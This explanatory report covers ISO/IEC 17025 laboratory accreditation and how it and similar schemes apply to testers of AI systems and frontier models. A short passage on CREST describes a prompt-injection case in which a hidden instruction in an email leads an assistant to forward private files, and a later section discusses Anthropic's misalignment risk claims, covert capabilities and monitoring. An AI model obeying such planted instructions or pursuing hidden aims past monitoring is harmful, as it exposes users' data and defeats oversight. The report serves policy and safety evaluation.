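# ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory accreditation and the accredited testing of AI models

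## What does ISO/IEC 17025 require, and what does accreditation prove?

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it jointly. It sets general requirements for the competence, impartiality and consistent operation of laboratories of any size. Customers and regulators mostly rely on it through accreditation, in which an authoritative body examines a laboratory against the standard and formally recognises that it can do particular tests competently. These laboratories usually test things like food, building materials and car parts. More recently, governments, health-care groups and AI policy researchers have drawn on the same system, or on similar schemes, to decide whom to trust with tests of AI models.

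The standard grew out of ISO/IEC Guide 25. According to LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025*, ISO issued the first edition in late 1999 and a second in May 2005, which brought the wording closer to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. ISO published the current, third edition, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, in November 2017. Its foreword lists the main change as a shift from prescriptive requirements towards performance-based ones. A laboratory now has more freedom in how it reaches a valid result, but it also has more to demonstrate.

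As of December 2026, there is no sign that a revision of ISO/IEC 17025 has begun. ISO confirmed the 2017 edition in a periodic review that started in August 2023. JSA's *令和8年度 第2回ISO上層委員会 報告会* (2026), a July briefing from the Japanese Standards Association, covers new and pending editions of several related standards but does not list 17025 among them. The last revision started in February 2015, and SAC's *ISOIEC 17025 at Final Stage of Revision* (2017), a notice from Singapore's accreditation body, gave laboratories three years after publication to migrate. At that pace, laboratories would have until late 2032 to migrate to a revision begun in early 2027.

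### The requirements in order

The requirements run from clause 4 to clause 8, and they are easier to follow with a case in hand. Suppose a town's water utility pays a laboratory to measure the lead in water from a kitchen tap, and the legal limit is 10 micrograms per litre. (The figures below are invented.)

Clause 4 covers impartiality and confidentiality. ISO defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity", meaning that the laboratory has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they do not adversely affect its work. The laboratory must continually look for conflicts, including in its ownership, management, finances and contracts, and be able to show how it removes or minimises each one. It must also tell the customer in advance about anything it intends to make public, and treat nearly everything else as proprietary. A laboratory that finds high lead levels in a utility's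 water therefore reports them to the utility, and can tell the households who drink the water only if the law, the contract or the utility allows it.

Clause 5 requires the laboratory to be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, and to document the range of activities for which it meets the standard. It may claim conformity only for that range, which excludes work it hands to outside providers on an ongoing basis.

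Clause 6 covers people, facilities and equipment. The laboratory must document the education, training and skills that each function needs, authorise staff for specific tasks and monitor their competence. It must also control the conditions in its rooms, which matters in lead testing because a little contaminated dust can spoil a measurement in micrograms. Equipment includes software, reference data and reference materials as well as instruments.

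The clause also requires metrological traceability, a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference. Each calibration adds to the uncertainty of the final result. For example, an instrument that measures lead produces a signal, which the analyst can convert into a concentration only after running solutions of known lead content. Somebody must have established that content against a better reference, and that reference against a better one still. The chain normally ends at a national metrology institute, which keeps a country's measurement standards, and at the International System of Units (SI). The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2026) reports that institutes from more than 100 countries take part in the arrangement for accepting one another's measurements. For quantities that can't be traced to the SI, PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Working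 Document* (2017), the checklist that this US accreditation body gives its assessors, allows other references. These include certified reference materials and clearly described methods or consensus standards accepted as fit for purpose, provided that suitable comparisons support them.

Clause 7 covers a job from the first enquiry to the report. Before starting, the laboratory and the utility agree on what the utility wants and how the laboratory will measure it. If the utility asks for an outdated method, the laboratory has to say so. When the laboratory adopts a standard published method for lead in water, it must verify the method by showing that its own staff and instruments can achieve the required performance. If it invents a method, modifies one or uses one outside its intended scope, it must go further and validate the method, which means producing evidence that the method is fit for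 its intended use. ISO gives the example of a laboratory that wants to apply a procedure for nitrogen in water to human blood serum. Validation can draw on reference materials, deliberate variation of the test conditions, or comparison with other methods and laboratories. If the laboratory later changes a validated method in a way that affects the original validation, it must validate the method again.

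A laboratory that does its own sampling needs a plan to control factors that affect the result. For example, water that has stood in a lead pipe overnight will contain more lead than water from a tap that has run for five minutes. The laboratory must also label the bottle unambiguously, protect it from contamination, and keep records good enough for someone to repeat the work under nearly the same conditions.

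Say the reading comes out at 9.0 micrograms per litre. The laboratory must now evaluate its measurement uncertainty, the range of values that it could reasonably attribute to what it measured. In the usual procedure the analyst expresses each source of error as a standard deviation. Suppose these are 0.5 for scatter between repeat measurements, 0.4 for lead lost in preparation and 0.3 for the calibration solution. Independent contributions combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

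√(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.71

Doubling this gives a range that covers about 95 per cent of cases, here 9.0 ± 1.4, or 7.6 to 10.4. The legal limit of 10 is inside that range, so whether the water passes depends on the decision rule, which states how the laboratory takes uncertainty into account when it declares a pass or a fail. If the rule compares only the reading with the limit, the water passes, with roughly an 8 per cent chance (for normally distributed errors) that the true value is over 10. Under a stricter rule that requires the whole range to be below the limit, the water does not pass. Unless the specification already contains a rule, the laboratory has to agree one with the customer, and the report has to state it. Uncertainty from sampling also counts. If sampling adds a standard uncertainty of 1.0, the result becomes about 9.0 ± 2.4. For test methods that do not permit a rigorous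 calculation of uncertainty, the standard accepts an estimate based on theory or practical experience.

A laboratory could do all this and still be consistently wrong, so clause 7 also requires continuing checks on the validity of results. Internal checks include running a control solution every day to watch for drift and adding blind samples to the queue. In interlaboratory comparisons, several laboratories measure the same or similar items. If the organiser uses the comparison to judge the participants, it is called proficiency testing. PJLA expects at least one proficiency test a year and coverage of everything on the laboratory's list within four years. If a check shows that a calibration solution had degraded, the laboratory must assess the effect on earlier results and, where necessary, notify customers and recall the work.

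The final report identifies the method, the item, the dates and the person who authorised the report. It normally also states that the results relate only to the items tested. If the utility filled the bottle itself, the report must add that the results apply to the sample as received. Any conclusion about the town's water supply needs further argument, because the report covers only one bottle.

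Clause 8 requires a management system with controlled documents, internal audits, corrective action and regular management reviews. A laboratory can build one from the standard's own list of requirements (Option A) or rely on an existing ISO 9001 system that supports clauses 4 to 7 (Option B). A laboratory with an ISO 9001 system must still meet the technical clauses.

### How accreditation works

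A laboratory can follow the standard on its own, but accreditation adds an outside examination. *National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) Procedures and General Requirements* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020) describes the process at NVLAP, the accreditation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The laboratory applies with its management documents and a list of the tests it wants covered, and it pays the fees that fund the programme. NVLAP picks assessors whose knowledge matches those tests, and the laboratory may object to an assessor with a conflict of interest. The assessors read the documents and then visit, normally for one to five days. They interview staff, inspect equipment and records, and can watch the laboratory perform tests. In the lead-testing example, an assessor who knows trace-metal analysis might stand beside the analyst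 during a run. The laboratory has 30 days to respond to any shortcomings with an analysis of the cause and evidence of the correction. NVLAP considers these findings and responses along with any proficiency-test results it requires, and resolves every shortcoming with the laboratory before granting accreditation.

A successful laboratory receives a certificate and a scope of accreditation, the published list of tests for which NVLAP found it competent. The scope is more informative than the certificate. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, directs readers of its *ISO/IEC 17025:2017* certificates to use them together with the laboratory's published schedule, which lists its accredited tests. If a laboratory's scope lists only lead in drinking water, its accreditation doesn't cover arsenic in drinking water or lead in paint.

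Accreditation also lapses if a laboratory doesn't maintain it. NVLAP visits the laboratory again during the first year and every two years after that, and may make unannounced visits in between. It can suspend or revoke accreditation for all or part of a laboratory's scope, and posts those decisions publicly.

### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies check one another against their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, described the evaluators as generally senior staff of experienced accreditation bodies, who spend time at the applicant's office. A body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, under which signatories accept each other's accreditations as technically equivalent. South Korea or the United States can therefore accept a Swiss test report without further testing, according to the Swiss Accreditation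 Service's *The accreditation network*.

Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran this arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, while the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran a parallel one for certification and for validation and verification. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both organisations. In *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), Global ACI promises a single arrangement with the same coverage and continued recognition of existing accreditations. The system it inherited included over 114,600 accredited laboratories, according to *Update from the Secretariat* in ILAC's last newsletter.

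Regional groups go through the same kind of review, and European Accreditation, the group for Europe, undergoes one every four years. The ISO committee that writes the rules does not carry out assessments, so confidence in the system depends heavily on whether accreditation bodies are willing to find fault with their peers.

### Testing, inspection, verification and certification

Accreditation bodies also accredit organisations other than laboratories, under different standards. People outside the field often confuse these standards, but the differences between them determine what a reader can conclude from a certificate.

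| Standard | Kind of body | Its task | In the water example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing or calibration laboratory | Measures or tests an item | Lead in this bottle: 9.0 ± 1.4 micrograms per litre |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | Examines a product, process, service or installation against requirements | Whether the plumbing in a school meets the rules |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | Validation or verification body | Checks a claim that someone else makes | Whether the utility really replaced the 4,000 lead pipes it reports |
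| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Management-system certification body | Audits how an organisation runs itself | Whether the utility has a working quality system |

ISO/IEC 17025 and ISO/IEC 17029 use the word "validation" in confusingly different ways. Under 17025, a laboratory validates a method, whereas 17029 covers the validation and verification of claims. In 17029, verification means checking whether something already reported, such as last year's greenhouse-gas emissions, is true, and validation means checking whether a claim about the future is plausible.

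The type of accreditation in the last row of the table is already used for AI. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop or use AI. UKAS has accredited BSI, the British standards and certification company, under ISO/IEC 17021-1 to certify organisations against it, the first such accreditation that UKAS has granted. UKAS examined BSI's competence as an auditor, and BSI audits how a company governs its AI work. Neither step requires anyone to put questions to a model and score its answers. The announcement describes ISO/IEC 42001 as "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and in line with good practice, but a management-system certificate cannot support that claim, because a company could hold one and still release a model that fails a safety test.

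### Safety and independence

An accredited test report contains a measurement, but it does not declare the product safe. Leaman and Hackett require reports that mention NVLAP to state that the client must not use them to claim product certification, approval or endorsement by the US government. They also forbid laboratories to call themselves "certified" instead of "accredited". Certifying a product is a separate activity with its own standard, ISO/IEC 17065. In the water example, someone still has to decide which contaminants matter, what limits to set and how many taps to sample, and the laboratory's accreditation does not show that those choices are right.

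Accreditation also does not show that the laboratory is independent of whoever made the thing it tests. ISO took its definition of impartiality from the standard for certification bodies, but deleted "independence" from a note listing words that convey the idea. In practice, NVLAP and other accreditation bodies accept manufacturers' in-house laboratories. AZoM's *Anton Paar Expands Accredited ISO 17025 Calibration Services* (2026) reports that the instrument maker Anton Paar has widened the accredited services of the calibration laboratory at its headquarters in Graz. In September 2026 Abingdon Health's *UKAS ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation* announced accreditation for a laboratory belonging to the company, which develops and manufactures rapid diagnostic tests. The announcement accurately offers customers an "independently assessed" basis for confidence, but the independent party is UKAS, not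 the laboratory.

There are decent reasons for the rule. Manufacturers often have the best equipment and the people who understand the product, and separate ownership would not remove every pressure, since an outside laboratory also depends on its customers' money. The standard treats both ownership and money as risks for the laboratory to manage and the assessor to check. The inspection standard goes further and classifies bodies by their independence. Its 2026 edition, as JSA explains, has two classes, Type A for bodies independent of the parties involved and non-A for the rest. ISO/IEC 17025 has no such classes, so readers have to look up who owns a laboratory to learn whether it belongs to the manufacturer.

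## Which AI testers have been accredited so far, and for what?

The clearest cases of AI testing under ISO/IEC 17025 involve narrow products such as image classifiers and face recognition. Other schemes, two of which opened in 2026, cover chatbots and AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), but their organisers wrote their own criteria. Being "accredited" to test AI can therefore mean quite different things.

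| Tester | Who accredits or certifies it | Against what | For which tests | Independence from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong-Eui University institute, South Korea | KOLAS, the national accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17025 | Performance of machine-learning classifiers | University institute, but the standard does not require independence |
| Biometric laboratories such as iBeta, US | NVLAP | ISO/IEC 17025 | Recognition errors and resistance to fakes | Often separate companies, but the standard does not require it |
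| Assurance service providers, US | Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) | CHAI's own handbook | Health-care AI, as the customer specifies | Providers must disclose conflicts |
| Five firms in Singapore | AI Verify Foundation, a government subsidiary | Its own criteria | Generative AI applications, within each firm's scope | Third-party firms |
| Security-testing companies | CREST, a cybersecurity membership body | Its own standard | Security of systems that use generative AI | Outside service providers |
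| NVIDIA's Halos laboratory, US | ANAB, a US accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection | Safety of robots and other machines built with Halos | Belongs to the supplier of the platform |

### Classifiers and face recognition

KOLAS has extended the accreditation of an institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan to cover ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification for measuring how well a machine-learning model sorts items into fixed categories. The Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* calls the institute the first in southeastern Korea able to issue accredited reports against international AI standards, so laboratories elsewhere in the country may have been able to do so earlier. The institute's scope covers 22 specifications in all, including some for software, data quality and functional safety.

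In another invented example, a factory uses a model to find cracked welds in photographs. The laboratory runs the model on 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a crack. The model flags 60 photographs, and 40 of them show a crack. Its recall, the share of cracks it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 80 per cent. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all photographs it labels correctly, is 97 per cent, but a model that never flagged anything would score 95 per cent. A laboratory therefore has to choose its measures with care and report the data behind them, and TS 4213 gives laboratories a common way to do both.

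The calculation works because every photograph has one right label and the model can give only two answers. A general-purpose language model writes free text on almost any subject, and many questions have several acceptable answers. Some abilities that worry safety evaluators, such as carrying out a cyberattack, also take many steps to demonstrate. A laboratory could ask a language model to sort emails into spam and not spam and apply TS 4213 to the answers, but its report would cover only that task.

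Laboratories have tested biometric products under accreditation for much longer. Modern face recognition relies on machine learning, and iBeta, a Colorado company, is accredited under NVLAP's biometrics testing programme. A laboratory recruits people whose identities it knows, then counts how often the system accepts the wrong person (a false match) and how often it rejects the right one (a false non-match). Each rate is hard to interpret without the other because a stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

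The number of trials limits what the laboratory can claim about rare errors. If it makes n independent comparisons between different people and sees no false match, the highest error rate p that is consistent with this at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Three thousand comparisons without an error can support a claim that the error rate is at most about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is as low as 1 in a million.

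Biometric laboratories also try to fool systems with printed photographs, video replays and masks, following ISO/IEC 30107-3. They present each type of fake repeatedly and report how often the system accepts it. This is probably the closest that established accredited testing comes to jailbreaking a chatbot, which means tricking it into breaking its own rules. In both cases the tester tries to defeat the product, and the result holds only for the attacks tried, so a system that rejects every paper mask may still accept a silicone one.

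### Language models

It is still unclear whether any laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 scope lists language model evaluations, although testing companies sell them. GRG Metrology, a Chinese testing company, told investors in October 2026 that it evaluates large models, datasets, algorithms and robots, according to 每日经济新闻's *广电计量：已开展数据集质量评测、大模型测评与备案、具身智能质量测评等服务业务* (2026). It described the business as small and still developing. A customer would need to check the company's published scope to see whether any accreditation covers these tests.

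China has a published method that a laboratory could include in its scope of accreditation. 国家标准化管理委员会's *人工智能 大模型* (2025), a national standard in force since February 2025, contains metrics and methods for testing how well large models understand and generate content. A laboratory that adopted it unchanged would have to verify the method but not validate it.

Companies can also use an accreditation for one activity to promote another. In October 2026 BSI launched AI assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language-model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026). It promotes its language-model assessment partly by citing its status as a "triple accredited" certification body for ISO/IEC 42001. The accreditations come from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch body RvA. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" in AI auditing when it announced the UKAS accreditation. All three accreditations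 cover audits of management systems, not tests of models.

Taiwan's digital ministry launched the AI Product and System Evaluation Center in 2023, according to Taipei Tech's *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023). Taiwan News reports that the centre has since assessed 163 large language models for their grasp of traditional Chinese, their understanding of Taiwanese society and their alignment with Taiwan's values. A score for alignment with a country's values depends heavily on who wrote the questions, and a laboratory can't check it against a reference as it can a measurement of lead.

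Meishi Journal's *台灣AIEC評測中心42款模型實測指南* describes how Taiwan's AIEC evaluation centre separates testing from verification, with a central office that sets methods, a verification body and a testing laboratory. Timmy Lin, speaking for the centre in a transcript on archive.tw, said it also planned to help private companies set up AI testing laboratories and to align its work with international certification systems. Dividing the work this way within a government programme does not amount to accreditation, though the centre's plans could eventually produce accredited laboratories.

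### CHAI's assurance laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems, technology companies, patient advocates and others, made a more ambitious attempt to build AI testing on ISO/IEC 17025. It wanted a network of laboratories to test medical AI models before hospitals used them. A rural clinic, for example, might want a model that predicts sepsis but have no staff who can check one. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* describes a plan for laboratories to measure accuracy, compare results across groups of patients, simulate deployment and continue monitoring the model in use. The results would be public.

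In October 2024 CHAI (2024) announced a draft framework for certifying these laboratories. It developed the framework with the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) and several emerging laboratories, and based it on ISO 17025. The federal certification programme for electronic health records had already used the same standard. CHAI's draft required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with model developers and to protect data and intellectual property. It also took data quality requirements from draft Food and Drug Administration guidance. CHAI expected the certification process to be available by the end of April 2025.

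ISO/IEC 17025 allows even a manufacturer to own the laboratory, so CHAI expected too much when it wrote that conformance helps to ensure that laboratories are "free of any commercial conflicts of interests". Requiring disclosure is more realistic, although a disclosed conflict may still affect the work.

The plan also drew objections from Republican members of the House of Representatives in 2024. CHAI's members included large technology companies and hospital systems that develop AI themselves, and the Republicans argued that such organisations could end up judging, and charging, their smaller competitors. Start-ups had a similar worry, and some did not want to hand their models to a laboratory with ties to a rival. Another objection was that a model that does well on a central laboratory's data may do badly in a particular hospital, which has its own patients and record-keeping. CHAI replied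 that its laboratories would complement local testing. After the change of administration in 2025, officials at the federal health department publicly distanced themselves from the coalition.

CHAI produced a certification scheme in 2025, but for "assurance service providers" rather than laboratories. *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook v.1* (Hill, 2025) lists six areas of criteria. Providers must disclose and minimise conflicts of interest, protect developers' intellectual property and follow standard processes for handling data. They must also show that the data meets the developer's specification and that the performance report meets parameters the developer has approved. The sixth area is optional publication of results. The list does not include accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. The political objections may explain the change, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

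The rules on conflicts of interest survived in some detail. Hill prohibits undisclosed partnerships between model developers and data suppliers, and payments that depend on a particular result. A company that both supplies data and sells AI models may take part if it keeps the two activities separate. The penalties for wilful or negligent violations are mild. A provider receives a written warning for the first violation and loses its listing for three months for the second. After the third, CHAI removes the provider, which can seek certification again in a year.

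The technical requirements changed more. Providers normally need a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls over security and related matters worked over a period of time. The report is useful for a company that holds patient data, but it doesn't show that the company can test a model correctly. Providers that offer validation reports must also use CHAI's testing frameworks for particular uses, such as sepsis prediction. CHAI decides case by case what evidence shows that a provider's work is consistent, and may accept written policies or the use of a suitable platform, whereas NVLAP's assessors can watch a laboratory's staff perform a test.

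Making results public became the customer's choice. CHAI does not receive confidential results unless the customer agrees in writing, so a developer whose model does badly can keep that private. ISO/IEC 17025 also treats results as confidential by default, and public results were CHAI's own addition.

The handbook's opening notice still reflects the earlier plan. It lets "CHAI-certified laboratories" use the logo on reports about "testing and calibration within the scope of accreditation". Otherwise, Hill describes a private scheme outside any government regulatory process. A certified provider's report does not replace the clearance a medical device needs before sale.

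### Singapore and CREST

The first five firms accredited under Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026). Ng Cher Pong, chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, announced them on 14 October 2026. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary (Economic Development Board, 2026), runs the programme, which is now open. Businesses had wanted outside testers but had no clear definition of a qualified one.

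According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check a firm's claimed testing services against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models. The programme is therefore much closer to chatbot testing than TS 4213 is. The foundation also examines the firm's track record, finances and capacity, and expects a commitment to do business in Singapore, which a laboratory assessor under ISO/IEC 17025 would have no reason to ask for. The criteria on the foundation's page do not cover whether a firm may test a system it helped build.

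Accreditation under Singapore's programme is free and lasts 12 months. Charging no fee helps small firms and means the foundation does not depend on them for income. But the foundation also wants to build up the local testing industry and offers accredited firms introductions to customers, so it has some reason to want applicants to pass. Accreditation bodies in the international system face their own pressures, but their peers review them. Singapore's programme uses its own criteria and is not part of that system, so foreign regulators do not have the same reason to accept reports from the firms it accredits.

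According to the foundation, accreditation recognises a firm's ability to assess a documented set of risks and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that Ng said at the launch that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. On the same day, IMDA released a separate kit for testing agents, which looks at an agent's actions throughout a task as well as its final output. A company that wants an agent tested should therefore check that the firm's accreditation covers agents. An assessment also does not cover later changes to a system, such as a bank's change to its chatbot a week afterwards.

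CREST, a not-for-profit cybersecurity body, accredits companies for penetration testing, in which testers attack a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses. In August 2026 it launched an accreditation for companies that test the security of systems built on generative AI (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). CREST assesses a company's technical expertise, methods, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together.

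The standard covers the whole system around a model, including its instructions, data sources, memory and connected tools. This makes sense for security, because an attacker may never need to defeat the model itself. Suppose an assistant can read and send email. A hidden instruction in an incoming message might make it forward private files, and a tester who examined only the model's answers to typed questions could miss this. The accreditation is much less informative about other problems, such as incorrect medical advice.

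Buyers could easily confuse this accreditation with one that CREST introduced a month earlier, in July, for companies that use AI to carry out penetration tests, whatever kind of system they are testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists ten firms that hold the July accreditation, including ImmuniWeb and Packetlabs. That accreditation doesn't show that a firm can test a client's AI.

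### NVIDIA's inspection laboratory

NVIDIA's case differs from the others because a developer owns the laboratory, though its accreditation comes from within the international system. NVIDIA sells Halos, a set of safety-related hardware and software for robots and other machines that use AI. ANAB has accredited the company's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. In June 2025, ANAB widened the scope to cover factory automation, mobile robots, forklifts, humanoid robots, autonomous surgery and farm machinery (ANAB, 2025).

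For humanoids, ANAB listed IEC 61508, which concerns the functional safety of electronic systems, meaning roughly that safety functions work when needed. For autonomous forklifts, it also listed ISO 13849, which covers the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe. An inspector might examine whether a forklift reliably stops when its sensors detect a person. Testing a language model for weapons knowledge or deception of its users would require different expertise, and none of the listed applications covers such testing.

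ANAB (2026) described the laboratory as its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, and presented the accreditation as an advance in "independent assurance". ANAB is independent of NVIDIA, and its assessment offers evidence that the laboratory works competently and manages its conflicts of interest. But the laboratory serves companies that build with NVIDIA's platform, and NVIDIA has a commercial interest in their success. A finding that Halos itself was at fault would also reflect badly on NVIDIA, which employs the inspectors.

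ANAB did not state the laboratory's independence type in either announcement. Type A, the independent class, seems unlikely because NVIDIA supplies part of what its laboratory inspects.

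## Should evaluators of frontier models be accredited, and by whom?

In the United States, nobody yet needs a licence to evaluate a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. But evaluators need the developer's cooperation to examine anything that ordinary customers can't see. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluations happen because a developer invites or hires the evaluator, so the developer sets the terms. Developers have withheld details of their models and given evaluators very little time.

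METR, a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under better and worse terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR how Anthropic had judged the risks of its own systems. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The terms had improved by November, when METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For this review, Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and could redact only non-public information. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

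The blogger SE Gyges, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. But the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority stands, however honest the reviewers are.

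### Much of the work is not testing

Jurkovic and colleagues assessed an argument for their October review and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that argument on eight claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Among them are the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the company has analysed the possible threats well enough, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the last claim partly with its experience of earlier models.

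A laboratory could test some of the evidence under these claims, such as how well Anthropic's monitoring detects misbehaviour, but not whether Anthropic has overlooked a threat. Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they did not think the report could confidently rule out misalignment. Their review was an expert judgement about how far evidence supports a conclusion. ISO/IEC 17029, the standard for bodies that check other people's claims, suits this kind of work better than ISO/IEC 17025, although a reviewer would still need agreed criteria to check the claims against.

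In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine a whole company, including its information security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They argue that a model can cause harm without reaching the public, and that a test of one model can't reveal all the risks in the organisation around it. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 could therefore cover an auditor's model tests but little of the rest of the audit.

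### What the new laws require

US legislators have mostly taken up the independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-approved body that assesses AI systems independently of their developers. Some of the measures below only approve or register evaluators, while others require developers to use one.

| Measure | Status | Must developers undergo an evaluation? | Who approves the evaluators? |
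|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency, which must set criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Became law 9 September 2026 | No, but only registered auditors may sell covered audits from 1 January 2029 | The same agency keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | No, the pilot is voluntary | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs |
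| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | No approving body specified |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes, twice a year | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

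California's SB 813 has attracted the most attention, but it places no duty on developers. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to engage an IVO to develop or operate an AI system in the state. The agency has a 2028 deadline to develop application requirements, approval criteria and procedures for suspending an IVO. Applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they will use. Approved IVOs must report every year on their methods, funding and governance.

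CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) traces the bill to a much stronger 2025 version, in which the Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. The enacted law includes neither the certificates nor the presumption. An audit under a standard identified through SB 813 is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. Connecticut offers somewhat more, since a company that passes verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

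AB 1405 regulates people who sell AI audits. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law, which is different from measuring what a model can do. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would have extended the job ban for 12 months afterwards. Registration involves a fee and disclosures, and the public can report misconduct, but the official summary does not describe any assessment of auditors' competence.

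Illinois places obligations on developers and requires auditors to assess catastrophic risks. Auditors must also be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. But without a body to approve auditors, it may be hard to tell before an audit starts whether the auditor meets either condition.

Neither federal proposal is law. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, but the table describes the version introduced in July.

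SB 813 does not name ISO/IEC 17025 or any other ISO standard. But it directs the agency to consider existing standards, including those of international bodies, so the agency could adopt 17025 as one of its criteria. Neither the official summary of AB 1405 nor Kalkar and colleagues' account of the other measures mentions 17025. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, sees the California laws as groundwork for later audit requirements (quoted in MLex, 2026). If Gluck is right, the agency's choice of criteria will matter much more than the current law suggests.

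The European Union's AI Act gives accreditation a larger role, but mainly for products. Some high-risk AI systems need an assessment by a "notified body". National authorities designate these bodies, which can use an accreditation certificate to support their application for designation. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can run evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

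### Who should do the approving?

An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, is an obvious candidate. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has CAISI, which is part of NIST. Besides licensing private testers, such an institute could test models itself or supply reference methods that other testers use to check their own work. Supplying methods would be similar to what a national metrology institute does when it maintains the references that laboratories rely on to measure lead in water, while leaving routine testing to those laboratories.

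CAISI already tests models, and US proposals would give it other jobs as well. The Great American AI Act would have it license IVOs, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have it develop evaluation frameworks and standards. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the body that approves evaluators should not also evaluate models, because doing both creates a conflict of interest.

The argument is convincing when the same body licenses testers and tests models itself. Suppose an institute tests a model and finds no dangerous hacking ability, and a private tester it licensed then finds one. The institute has to decide whether the tester's work was sound, and a decision in the tester's favour would expose its own mistake. Other testers might then hesitate to contradict an institute that can end their business.

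Separating accreditation from testing has a drawback, because people who never test models will soon struggle to judge those who do. Accreditation bodies such as NVLAP deal with this by bringing in assessors who know the relevant tests. An institute could lend its staff as assessors, provided they don't assess anyone whose results they have disputed.

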